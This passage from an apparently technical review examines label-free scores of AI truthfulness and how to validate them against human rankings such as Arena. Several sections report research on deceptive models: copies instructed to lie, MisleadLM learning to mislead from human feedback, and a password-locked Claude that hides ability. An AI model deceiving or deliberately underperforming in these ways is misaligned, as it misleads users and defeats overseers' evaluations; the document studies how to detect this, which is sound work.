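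The researchers treated mutual predictability's match with Arena as support for that score, and the web-prediction score's lack of a match as evidence against it. They did not treat either result as evidence about Arena. This is reasonable for a first screening, but if researchers keep only the scores that match votes, those scores will tend to match votes whether or not they track truth.

### Consistency as a judge

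Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, ask each model to act as a judge and rank it by how consistently it prefers one competitor to another. The ranking does not use the model's own answers to users' questions. They reason that a strong model should be a good judge, and a good judge should be consistent.

Their material was 2,800 pairs of answers from Arena, covering 140 pairings of 35 models. They did not use the human votes on these answers. Each of 24 judges first wrote a paragraph comparing two answers, then chose one or declared a tie. For each pairing, let p be the share of contests that the judge awards to the first model, with a tie counting as half a win. The consistency score is:

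1 − 4 × the average of p(1 − p)

If a judge prefers model A to model B in 18 of 20 contests, p is 0.9 and the score for that pairing is 1 − 4 × 0.09, or 0.64. A judge that splits the contests 12 to 8 scores only 0.04. But a judge that prefers A in 2 of the 20 also scores 0.64, even if A is clearly the better model. The formula doesn't measure whether the verdicts are right, so a judge that always chose the longer answer could score very well.

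Consistency nevertheless had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with the judges' own Arena ratings, which ranged from 1008 to 1315. It placed models an average of 2.8 positions from their Arena rank, compared with about 8 for a random order of 24 models. Ratings predicted from consistency were off by an average of 35 points. Guessing the midpoint of the range every time would be off by an average of about 77 points if the models were spread evenly across it.

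The match was much weaker among models of similar strength. Ramaswamy and colleagues found three clusters in their results, with correlations of 0.74 among the weakest models, 0.76 in the middle and 0.12 among the strongest. Some of this drop is expected, since by the formula given earlier for a narrower spread of ability, a correlation of 0.91 should fall to about 0.59 within a third of the range. The top cluster was well below that, although each cluster contains few models. Someone choosing between today's leading models would learn little from such a score.

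Pairings of models with very different Arena ratings were the most informative. The ten pairings with the largest gaps were enough for a correlation of 0.88, and the top thirty reached the full 0.91. But picking those pairings requires the human ratings that the method is supposed to replace, so a researcher without them would presumably need more pairings to get the same result.

### AlignEval and automatic contests

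Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, also rank models by how well they judge, but they score the verdicts against a reference. They first tested whether models that judge well also write good answers. GPT-4o compared the answers of 15 models with those of a fixed opponent, and the models were ranked by the results. The 15 models then judged pairs of answers and were ranked by their agreement with GPT-4o.

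Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A judge that agrees with GPT-4o 80% of the time when chance would produce 50% has a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

The two rankings were very similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97 on prompts from Arena-Hard, 0.94 on WildBench, and 0.84 on AlpacaEval, whose prompts are more open-ended. Liu and colleagues removed unclear cases by discarding any pair of answers for which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. This filter removed 51% of the Arena-Hard comparisons and 58% of those from AlpacaEval, and the correlation dropped significantly without it. As with consistency, the clearest comparisons were the most useful for separating strong judges from weak ones.

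Liu and colleagues turned this into a benchmark called AlignEval. Combined with IFEval, which uses software to check whether a model follows instructions, it had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with Arena's ranking of 23 models. AlignEval needs verdicts from people or a strong model as its reference, so it is not label-free. Once those verdicts exist, a new model can be tested without new votes or any evaluation of its own answers. AlignEval is meant to measure how well models satisfy human preferences, so agreement with Arena is the right test for it.

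Auto-Arena's debate-based ranking also aims at preference. Decentralized Arena, another automatic system in which language models judge other models, has reported a correlation of about 95% with Arena. The following table compares the rankings for which the type of correlation is clear:

| Ranking | What it measures | Models | Correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency as a judge | Whether a judge keeps preferring the same competitor | 24 | 0.91 (Pearson) |
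| AlignEval with IFEval | Agreement with reference verdicts, and following of checkable instructions | 23 | 0.94 (Spearman) |
| Auto-Arena | Success in debates, as judged by other models | 9 | 0.92 (Spearman) |
| Coherence | How well a model's answers predict one another | 8 | Varies with the judge (Pearson) |

The first three figures are too close, and come from too few models, to show which method matches Arena best. The mathematics ranking from *League of LLMs* did worse, reaching only 0.71. Methods with disappointing results may also be less likely to be published.

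These rankings give a baseline for judging mutual predictability. A model's consistency as a judge had a 0.91 correlation with Arena rankings, although the formula would also give a high score to a judge that was reliably wrong. The correlation presumably arises because stronger models tend to judge more consistently and also win more votes. Mutual predictability could correlate with Arena rankings for a similar reason if stronger models write answers that are easier to predict from one another. A correlation of around 0.9 would therefore show that mutual predictability is useful for separating strong models from weak ones, as many other scores are.

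### Scores without a comparison to a human ranking

No published work appears to compare peer prediction, the Martingale Score, TVD-MI or triplet ranking with a human ranking of models. Researchers introduced peer prediction and the Martingale Score with other tests, such as whether honest models outscored deceptive ones or whether a larger slope went with less accurate forecasts. Such tests can be more relevant than a match with human votes for a score that is supposed to measure truth.

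Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues compared GEM with human judgment in the form of an instructor's grades for individual reviews. A score can match people's judgments about which of two reviews is better and still rank models differently from Arena, for example if it consistently gives one model's style higher marks.

The truth-seeking post also reports tests of about a dozen designs for a judge model intended to detect answers that hide conceptual confusion, avoid giving offence at the expense of the evidence, or repeat common wisdom. The best design, based on debate, had a correlation of ρ = 0.595 with human annotations on difficult conceptual questions. For comparison, the post cites the agreement between two panels of reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, which it prints as 5.8, presumably meaning 0.58.

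By that standard the judge did well, but the comparison favours it. The researchers picked the best of a dozen designs, which makes a lucky result more likely, and they calibrated it on three human-labelled examples, so it is not fully label-free. According to the post, the correlation also might not hold if developers trained models to score well.

The missing comparisons would not be hard to make. The researchers' open-source software, TruthSeekingGym, can compute both mutual predictability and how predictable a model's changes of belief are. It works with models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, as well as models that run locally. A researcher could use it to score a few dozen models on the same questions and compare both scores with a single snapshot of Arena's ranking. The software is still an early test version, so the researcher would need to check its results.

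## What a correlation with human rankings can and cannot establish

Most comparisons between an automatic score and a human ranking cover few models. The coherence comparison used eight, and Huang and colleagues used ten to calculate their correlation of 0.73 between test scores and people's ratings. Samples this small leave the true correlation very uncertain.

### How many models

The usual way to estimate that uncertainty is to convert the correlation r to a scale on which errors are roughly normal:

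z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

With n independent models, the standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3). A correlation of 0.73 becomes a z of 0.93, and ten models give a standard error of 0.38, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.19 to 1.67. Converting back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) gives an interval of 0.19 to 0.93 for the correlation. The same steps give these intervals:

| Models | Interval around 0.73 | Interval around 0.90 |
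|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.43 to 0.98 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.19 to 0.93 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.42 to 0.89 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 40 | 0.54 to 0.85 | 0.82 to 0.95 |

The formula is for Pearson's r, and intervals for Spearman's ρ are slightly wider.

In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) measured how much the agreement between established benchmarks changes across random subsets of models. With few models, Kendall's tau typically varied by almost 0.25 from one subset to another. The tau between Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. They recommend using at least ten models, preferably more. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) used fifteen, which gives a standard error of about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. Fifteen models are enough to distinguish strong agreement from none, but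 not a correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.8.

*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compared its ranking with Arena's on five models and found a tau of 0.60, which it treated as descriptive rather than significant. The caution was justified, since a random ranking of five models reaches 0.60 or higher about 12% of the time.

A small sample can even suggest a relationship that does not exist. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two safety tests for AI agents. Their first seven models gave a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models that did well on one test did badly on the other. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

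### Models from the same family

The table assumes independent models, but models from one developer share training data and methods, so they tend to score alike on both measures. By a standard approximation, n models in families of m are worth about this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × s × t)

Here s and t are the shares of the variation in each measure that lie between families. Suppose 20 models come from five families of four, and both shares are 0.7. The effective number of models is then 20/(1 + 3 × 0.49), or about 8, so the interval around a correlation of 0.73 is closer to the interval for eight models than to that for 20.

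A more direct method is to draw developers at random with replacement, keep all the models from each one drawn, recalculate the correlation, and repeat this thousands of times. Wang and colleagues did this for a correlation of 0.72 between two tests of whether models comply with harmful requests. Their 19 models came from eight developers, and the interval was 0.17 to 0.97. Treating the models as independent would have given roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

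Researchers can also leave out near-duplicate models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used 114 models, chosen so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more.

### A wide range of ability

Adding very weak models is an easy way to raise a correlation, because very weak and very strong models will rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of a test whose results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025).

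The formula given earlier for a narrower spread of ability also applies to a wider one. Suppose a score correlates at 0.40 with Arena ratings among current models. If researchers add older and smaller models until the spread doubles, the expected correlation rises to 0.66. If the spread quadruples, it rises to 0.87. The relationship between score and ratings is the same in all three cases, so a correlation means little unless the reader knows which models were included.

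### What both measures share with general ability

A label-free score could match Arena just because both rise with general ability. The partial correlation estimates how much of the match remains among models of equal ability:

(r_SP − r_SG × r_PG) / √((1 − r_SG²)(1 − r_PG²))

Suppose a label-free score and a human preference ranking correlate at 0.80 with each other, and at 0.90 and 0.85, respectively, with general ability. Ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.85, or 0.765, between the score and the ranking. The partial correlation controlling for ability is 0.035/0.23, or about 0.15, so little of the association remains once ability is accounted for.

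The result depends heavily on how closely the ranking follows ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured this for Arena using 26 chat models that are now outdated. It put their scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning on a common scale and extracted the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This component accounted for about 70% of the variation and was used as the ability score. Arena ratings correlated with it at 0.62, and MT-Bench scores at 0.79. The ability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so Arena tracked ability almost as closely as those tests tracked each other.

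If the label-free score still correlates at 0.80 with the ranking and 0.90 with ability, the partial correlation would be:

| Correlation of the human ranking with ability | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.62 (Arena in 2024) | 0.71 |
| 0.72 (Compar:IA and the Epoch Capabilities Index) | 0.50 |
| 0.85 (the example above) | 0.15 |

General ability could therefore explain less than half of a 0.80 correlation, or nearly all of it. Finding out how much it explains requires measuring all three correlations on the same models.

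The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 tests into one scale according to Epoch AI, could be used to measure ability. But controlling for an imperfect measure removes only part of ability's effect. If the measure correlates at 0.95 with true ability, the partial correlation in the last row is 0.36 instead of 0.15. The estimate is also imprecise, because each control reduces the effective sample size by one model. With eight models, a partial correlation of 0.15 has a confidence interval from −0.68 to 0.81.

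Adjusting for ability can also remove real differences in truthfulness, because more capable models know more. A low partial correlation means that the score matches voters' rankings no better than any other measure of ability would, but the score may still measure truth.

Such matches are common. In data that Perlitz and colleagues collected up to January 2024, MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, had a rank correlation (tau) of 0.76 with Arena across 20 models. Based on the line they fitted between tau and Pearson correlation, this corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.86. A simple baseline for a label-free score is how well ranking the same models by MMLU score or release date matches Arena. If the label-free score does no better, its correlation with Arena is not evidence that it measures anything more than the baseline does.

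### Controls for length and style

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* controls for length and style but not for general ability. If length correlates at 0.3 with both the score and the ranking, controlling for it lowers a correlation of 0.80 between them only to 0.78. Controlling for ability in the example above lowers the same correlation to 0.15.

Studies of safety tests show why ability should be controlled for separately. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and checked whether tests of the same concept ranked the models similarly. The ranking from BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. BBQ's questions describe an ambiguous situation and ask, for example, which of two people is strong. The right answer is that there isn't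 enough information to tell, and a model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

Desai and colleagues also found that tests scored by a judge model resembled one another more than tests of the same concept did. Agreement between two scores that rely on judge models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Agreement with human votes is better evidence in this respect, because the votes come from a different method.

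Some correlations remain after controlling for ability. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between two tests of harmful compliance after adjusting for knowledge, as measured by MMLU and GPQA. Ability was almost unrelated to one of the two tests, so it could not have produced the correlation. But they also compared three safety tests with success at ordinary tasks, and none of those correlations was significant after the same adjustment.

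### From preference to truth

Even a precise correlation that survives these controls only connects the score to preference. How much it implies about truth depends on how closely preference follows truth. Let a be the correlation between score and preference, and b the correlation between preference and truth. The correlation between score and truth must then lie in this range:

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

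The product ab is what the score and truth have in common through preference. The second term covers everything that preference leaves unexplained in each of them. If those leftovers are unrelated, the correlation is simply ab. If they agree perfectly, it is at the top of the range, and if they are exact opposites, it is at the bottom. For a score that correlates with preference at 0.8, the results are:

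| Preference and truth | Lowest possible | If the leftovers are unrelated | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.33 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

The first row roughly represents the weak association in Arena's factuality audit. The third is close to the results from Compar:IA and RSI Arena, which compared votes with labelled tests. The last matches Remeli and Hardt's results with judge models, so it is optimistic for human voters.

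A hypothetical example shows how the correlation in the second row can be zero. Suppose the ranking depends on accuracy and warmth, which are unrelated, and correlates at 0.6 with accuracy and 0.8 with warmth. A score that measures only warmth will correlate at 0.8 with the ranking and at zero with accuracy. The formula guarantees a positive correlation with truth only if a² + b² is greater than 1, so when a is 0.8, b must be above 0.6.

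The formula applies only if all the correlations come from the same models, and it treats them as exact. A correlation of 0.8 measured on eight models could have a true value as low as 0.22. In that case, the score's correlation with truth could be as low as −0.23, even if preference and truth correlate at 0.9.

There may also be no single value for b, because a ranking that correlates with truthfulness in one domain may not do so in another. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* compared system prompts (standing instructions to a model) by how accurate they made models at forecasting and at reviewing academic papers. The two kinds of accuracy had zero correlation.

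Social scientists call agreement with an established measure of the same concept convergent validity. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out that this evidence requires the established measure to have been validated already. They argue that researchers often compare judge models with human ratings without first validating those ratings, which may not be valid.

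A judge model can agree well with human preferences and still be poor at judging correctness. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked 21 judge models on several tests. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, which tests agreement with preferences, but 19th on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge picks the objectively correct answer. MiniMax M2.7 came 16th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. The paper recommends validating a judge on at least two tests, one for preference and one for correctness. The same advice suits label-free scores.

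### How many versions the researchers tried

Reporting only the best of several judges, question sets or length adjustments inflates the correlation. The table shows by how much, giving the highest correlation to expect from scores that are all useless:

| Versions tried | 8 models | 20 models | 40 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 27 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

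Three types of judge, three sizes and three length adjustments already make 27 versions. The inflation figures are based on the assumption that versions are unrelated. Real versions resemble one another, so the inflation is smaller, but nobody can estimate it without knowing which versions the researchers tried. The choice of models also matters, as the seven-model subsets in the study by Wang and colleagues show.

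The simplest remedy is to choose the version on one set of models and report its correlation on another, ideally from different developers. If there are too few models to split, a shuffling test can account for the search:

1. Shuffle the human ratings randomly among the models.
2. Calculate the correlation for every version tried, and record the highest.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Count how often the highest correlation from shuffled ratings equals or exceeds the reported one.

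If 20% of the shuffles match the human rankings at least as well as the real scores do, the reported match could easily be luck. The test treats models as independent, so related models can make a match look more significant than it is.

Repeated runs also create extra chances to find a match. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested a safety score in which one model questions another and a third grades the conversation. For models with their safety training intact, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while the average of nine runs differed by 0.9. They treat any change of judge, questions or sampling settings as creating a new instrument, whose scores can't be compared directly with the old one's. By that standard, a match found with one judge does not validate the same formula with another judge.

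A judge model's scores need to be stable, but stability is little evidence that they match human ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judge models grade 300 answers three times each. The models gave the same score all three times for 97% and 92% of the answers, but their average scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.28 and 0.34.

Successful results are easier to interpret when failures are also reported. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* lists seven ways a model can fail to seek truth and reports promising measures for six. It also reports that the seventh measure, the web-prediction score, failed, so readers know that at least one measure did not match Arena.

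### Similar models and other versions of the ranking

People usually consult a ranking to choose between models of similar quality, which is where different tests agree least. Perlitz and colleagues measured agreement between tests on sets of models with neighbouring ranks and on random sets of the same size. Agreement was lower for neighbours, especially in small sets, and tests almost never agreed on the top three. The researchers advise reporting the correlation for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models.

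If the overall correlation is 0.80, the narrower range within each third of the models should by itself reduce it to about 0.41. With 30 models, each third contains ten, too few to tell 0.41 from zero. Averaging the correlations across the thirds gives an interval from about 0.01 to 0.70, which barely excludes zero. Testing whether a score can separate similar models therefore requires considerably more than 30 models.

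The validator can also compare the score with other versions of the human ranking, such as the ratings with and without style control. Arena's factuality setting is a more relevant test, because a score that measures the truth of models' claims should match the ranking more closely as factuality gets more weight.

Suppose preference and factuality correlate at 0.3, have equal variance across models, and are combined in a weighted average with 25% of the weight on factuality. A score that correlates with preference at 0.80 and is unrelated to factuality will correlate with the combined ranking at 0.70. If the score instead correlates with factuality at 0.6, its correlation with the combined ranking will be 0.87. The correlations with the preference and combined rankings use the same models, so a validator should estimate the uncertainty of the difference between them directly by resampling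 developers.

Because Arena's fact-checking rewards evasive answers, a label-free score that favours brief, cautious ones would also appear to improve.

### A cheap first filter

The strongest reason to compare a score with human votes is that the comparison can expose a broken score with little extra work. Arena has already rated hundreds of models on open-ended prompts, and its votes do not depend on the judge model that produced the label-free score. If a score's true correlation with Arena is 0.8, a sample of 20 independent models will show a correlation below 0.55 only about 2.5% of the time. A result near zero would therefore be strong evidence against the score for anyone who expects truthful models to be more popular.

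A score's failure to match human rankings can be more informative than a match. Suppose that 20% of proposed scores track truth and that 90% of those match Arena's rankings. Suppose also that half of the other 80% match because they follow general ability. The chance that a score tracks truth then rises from 20% to 31% if it matches Arena and falls to 5% if it does not.

Agreement with human rankings is a less suitable filter for honesty scores. Across the models tested with MASK, honesty correlated at −0.60 with training compute, while Ren, Basart and colleagues found that Arena ratings correlated with compute at 0.62. If both figures held for the same models, the formula for preference and truth, with compute in place of preference, would limit the correlation between honesty and Arena ratings to 0.26 at most. Researchers who required a match with voters would then reject even a perfect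 measure of honesty.

### What to report

A published comparison with a human ranking should include:

- the exact version and developer of every model, with its score and rating, so that others can recalculate the result;
- the leaderboard's date, category, style setting and factuality weight;
- the type of correlation, with an interval that allows for related models;
- the partial correlation after controlling for general ability, and the measure of ability used;
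- the correlation that MMLU scores or release dates achieve on the same models;
- the correlation among models of similar ability;
- every judge, question set and length adjustment tried, including those that failed;
- the variation between repeated runs;
- the evidence that the human ranking follows truth on the kind of question for which the score is meant.

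## Checks that do not depend on human preference

Researchers can test a label-free score without human votes, which avoids the doubtful inference that preferred answers are true. They can compute the score on questions with known answers, apply it to models told to lie, or optimize a model to raise its score and check whether its accuracy also rises.

### The Martingale Score and forecasting error

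He et al. compared belief entrenchment with forecasting accuracy, measured by the Brier score. Each data point was one combination of model, system prompt and reasoning style, tested on more than 100 questions. They used the absolute value of the slope, so over-reaction counted against a model as much as entrenchment did.

In forecasting, larger slopes went with larger errors. For step-by-step reasoning, a slope of zero corresponded to a Brier score just under 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 corresponded to a score just over 0.25. Answering 50% to every question scores exactly 0.25, so these models' forecasts contained very little information about the events. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports a similar range for its own models, from 0.20 to 0.27, compared with 0.15 for a crowd of human forecasters.

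The models' lack of knowledge may matter to the result. Suppose a model starts at 0.3 on half of its questions and at 0.7 on the rest, and its reasoning moves these beliefs to 0.2 and 0.8. The slope is 0.5. Whether this harms accuracy depends on how good the starting beliefs were:

| Starting beliefs | How often the answer is "yes" | Brier score before reasoning | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
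| Uninformed | 50% in both groups | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Informed but too cautious | 10% in the low group, 90% in the high group | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The same slope makes the uninformed model worse and the cautious one better. So a link between entrenchment and error among weak forecasters may not hold for models that start with better information.

The truth-seeking post states that entrenchment predicts worse performance in both forecasting and paper review, but He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate the link there. They blame noise in the acceptance decisions used as the answer key. Such noise would shrink the differences between Brier scores, but a strong link would probably still have been visible.

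The evidence for ranking models is even weaker. Six models and three prompts give only 18 combinations for each domain and style of reasoning. Some regressions control for the choice of model, so they show that a given model forecasts worse in conditions where it is more entrenched. They do not show that less entrenched models forecast better. The best evidence for that is DeepSeek R1, which was the least entrenched model and moved towards the true outcome more often than the others did on average.

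He et al. describe the link in forecasting as causal. But the prompt that increased entrenchment also told models not to mention any opposing argument, which could harm a forecast in other ways.

### Peer prediction on 37,079 questions

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on a much larger set of labelled questions. They combined several standard tests into 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. They rewrote the multiple-choice questions to require free-form answers, and used the answer key only to measure accuracy afterwards. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered the questions, and a Mistral model with 7 billion acted as the expert.

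The largest model tended to score highest and the smallest lowest. Qiu and colleagues treat size as a rough guide to the quality of a model's reasoning. However, almost any measure of general ability would show the same pattern.

The comparison with accuracy is more informative:

| Questions | Correlation between peer prediction score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 0.66 |
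| Other subjects | 0.33 |
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

Each data point is one model's average in one domain, so a correlation could arise just because every model scores higher in easy domains. Such a correlation would not help rank models. Qiu and colleagues therefore also compared the gap between two models' scores with the gap between their accuracies in the same domain, and found a positive relationship for every pair of models.

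The score worked best in subjects where answer keys are easiest to write. It was almost unrelated to accuracy in the humanities, where questions are closer to the open-ended ones that label-free scores are meant for. The negative figure for general knowledge may be partly due to chance, since it is presumably based on few data points.

Peer prediction was much less useful for single answers, where its correlation with correctness was at most 0.19. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge that scored each answer from 1 to 10 reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues attribute these low figures to comparing a continuous score with a yes/no outcome, but this explains only part of the shortfall. If half the answers were right, a normally distributed score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would still have a correlation of about 0.80.

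Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by trying several on a small set of labelled tasks. This avoids relying on Arena for the choice, but a score that works in one domain can fail badly in another. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a model finds its own answer, as a sign of error on three sets of factual questions. With a small Qwen model, the chance that a right answer looked more certain than a wrong one was 74% on TriviaQA and 70% on SciQ, but 30% on PopQA, where wrong answers usually looked more certain. Calibrating the score on labelled answers raised the PopQA figure to 61%, but people who need a label-free score don't have those labels.

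Methods trained on labels can also transfer poorly. *Circe* (2026) compared three label-free methods with two classifiers trained on labelled examples. On four standard tests, the classifiers separated right answers from wrong ones between 46% and 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All three label-free methods exceeded 55% on every test.

### Honest and deceptive copies of the same model

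Tests with known answers often do not show whether a score measures truth or general ability, because stronger models are usually more accurate. Qiu and colleagues dealt with this by comparing copies of one model. They told some copies to answer honestly and others to give false but extremely convincing answers. The copies have the same ability, so a score that reflects only ability cannot separate them.

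The experts ranged from 135 million to 7 billion parameters, and the models under test from 2 billion to 27 billion. Peer prediction still separated honest copies from deceptive ones when the expert was more than 100 times smaller than the model under test. An ordinary judge did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues paired one honest copy with one deceptive copy. The table gives the share of questions on which the honest copy scored higher under peer prediction:

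| Expert | Copies of Mistral 7B | Copies of Qwen2.5 7B | Copies of Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 360M | 72% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 80% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 70% | 44% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 53% | 67% | 65% |

A rate of 72% is too low to tell whether a particular answer is a lie. But if the questions were independent, the honest copy would almost certainly win a majority of 100 questions. In the table, the largest Qwen model did about as well as the smallest, while the 3-billion-parameter one favoured the deceptive copy of a larger related model. A smaller expert is not always better, so researchers need to test the specific expert they plan to use.

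Peer prediction might simply reward answers that resemble the majority's. To test this, Qiu and colleagues used three honest and three deceptive models from different families, so that neither side had a majority or a shared style. Smaller experts again detected deception better than larger ones.

They also tested MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being instructed to lie. Weak experts could still distinguish it from the model it was built on. This case is especially relevant to human rankings because MisleadLM learned to mislead from people's approval, so a score that agreed closely with such people's votes might have favoured it.

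### GPT-5's deliberately wrong solutions

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues ran a similar test of coherence using HARDMath, a set of difficult problems in applied mathematics. They gave groups of about five closely related problems to GPT-5 and asked for honest solutions to some groups and "incorrect but convincing" solutions to others. The judge, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, was far too weak to check the mathematics.

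When the judge assessed each solution separately, it gave higher probabilities to the wrong ones. The researchers then measured how much more probable a group of solutions was together than separately, and the honest solutions scored higher.

The paper uses the term "LLM-as-a-Judge" for the separate probabilities, but the model was never asked for a verdict. The result therefore shows that plain probability is a poor guide to truth. It does not show that a model asked to find mistakes would have failed.

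If the wrong solutions were shorter, that could also explain why they tended to have higher total probabilities and gain less from being read together. The researchers plot both scores against length, so readers can compare solutions of similar length, but they report no length-adjusted result.

### Lies and sincere mistakes

A score that passes these tests can detect when a model departs from its normal answers, but those answers may be false. Such a test would count LatGPT's mistaken answer about heliocentrism as the honest one.

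Sincere mistakes may also be harder to detect than invented lies, because a model with a false theory can apply it consistently and may be confident in it. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), small classifiers that read a model's internal activity separated right answers from wrong ones when trained on correctness, but not when trained to predict the model's uncertainty. Uncertainty was an especially weak guide on TruthfulQA, where models confidently repeat common misconceptions.

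Most of these experiments are artificial, even as tests of lying. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues caution that coherence might not detect deception that arises naturally or through adversarial training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about models specially trained to lie and proposes testing censored models instead.

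Other known cases would make the test harder. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to answer mathematics questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. Researchers know this model has the ability even when it answers incorrectly, so they could check whether a label-free score falls when the password is missing. Anthropic also found that Claude, without special training to do so, gave wrong answers to some multiple-choice questions when the prompt implied a harmful purpose.

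### Training a model to raise its score

A score can match accuracy across existing models and still be a bad training target. If the match comes from style or general ability, a model may learn to raise its score without becoming more accurate. Researchers can test for this by optimizing a model for the score and measuring its accuracy against an answer key that the training never uses.

Qiu and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used peer prediction, with an expert model of only 135 million parameters, to choose the better and worse answer in each of 120,000 pairs, and trained Llama to prefer the better ones. This restored most of the accuracy lost to the deceptive training, and worked better than having an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters choose the answers.

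The experiment shows that training with the score can undo a known fault, but not that it can teach a model new truths. The same training had little effect on ordinary models. The answers came from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, so presumably many pairs contrasted an honest answer with a deceptive one. Success therefore depends largely on the score's ability to detect lies, which the earlier tests had already shown.

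### Resampling answers for coherence

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues tested coherence without changing a model's weights. They had Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, answer 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. In each of 40 rounds, they kept a random quarter of its answers as examples and had it answer the other 75 problems again with those examples in the prompt. They never gave the model the correct answers or marked which of its answers were right. They repeated the experiment with 100 different samples of problems.

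Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% when the researchers kept a quarter of the answers in each round, but only to 27.7% when they kept 85%. Early runs had sometimes collapsed into a narrow set of poor answers, so the researchers drew about half of the new answers using the initial examples instead of the current ones.

The paper also reports an average peak of 45.9%, which is the mean of each run's best round. Identifying that round requires an answer key, and selecting the best result also inflates the figure through luck. If a run's true accuracy were 35.6% in every round and the errors were independent, its best result in 40 rounds of 100 problems would average about 46%. The real rounds share problems and some answers, so luck probably raises the peak by less than this, but the peak is still poor evidence of a larger improvement.

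A second experiment tested the model on 200 problems that never served as examples. Accuracy on these rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%, so the improvement was not limited to the answers being resampled. But on the original kind of sample, the quarter-kept version ended at 44.9% instead of the earlier 35.6%, so the size of the gain seems to depend heavily on the details of the setup.

Meta, the model's developer, reports 44.4% accuracy on GSM8K. The prompts differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that resampling may mostly have recovered an ability the model already had. Shrivastava and colleagues found that even examples with random labels can greatly improve a model's answers, which supports this interpretation. A comparison with examples not chosen for coherence would show how much of the gain comes from coherence itself.

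Qiu, Ismail and colleagues recommend stopping optimization early because they sometimes saw answers become unnatural after many rounds. Choosing when to stop requires another measure of quality. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes one for models trained on labelled test problems with majority agreement as the reward. Researchers track this reward alongside the true reward, which the model would have earned if its answers had been graded against the correct ones. If the agreement reward rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while the true reward stays at 0.5, the model's answers are becoming more consistent but not more accurate.

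### Is truth-seeking one ability?

The truth-seeking post extends this test by training models on one measure and evaluating them on others. Training was useless or harmful about half the time when the researchers tested it on a different measure or domain. If the measures all reflected a single ability, improving one should usually improve the rest.

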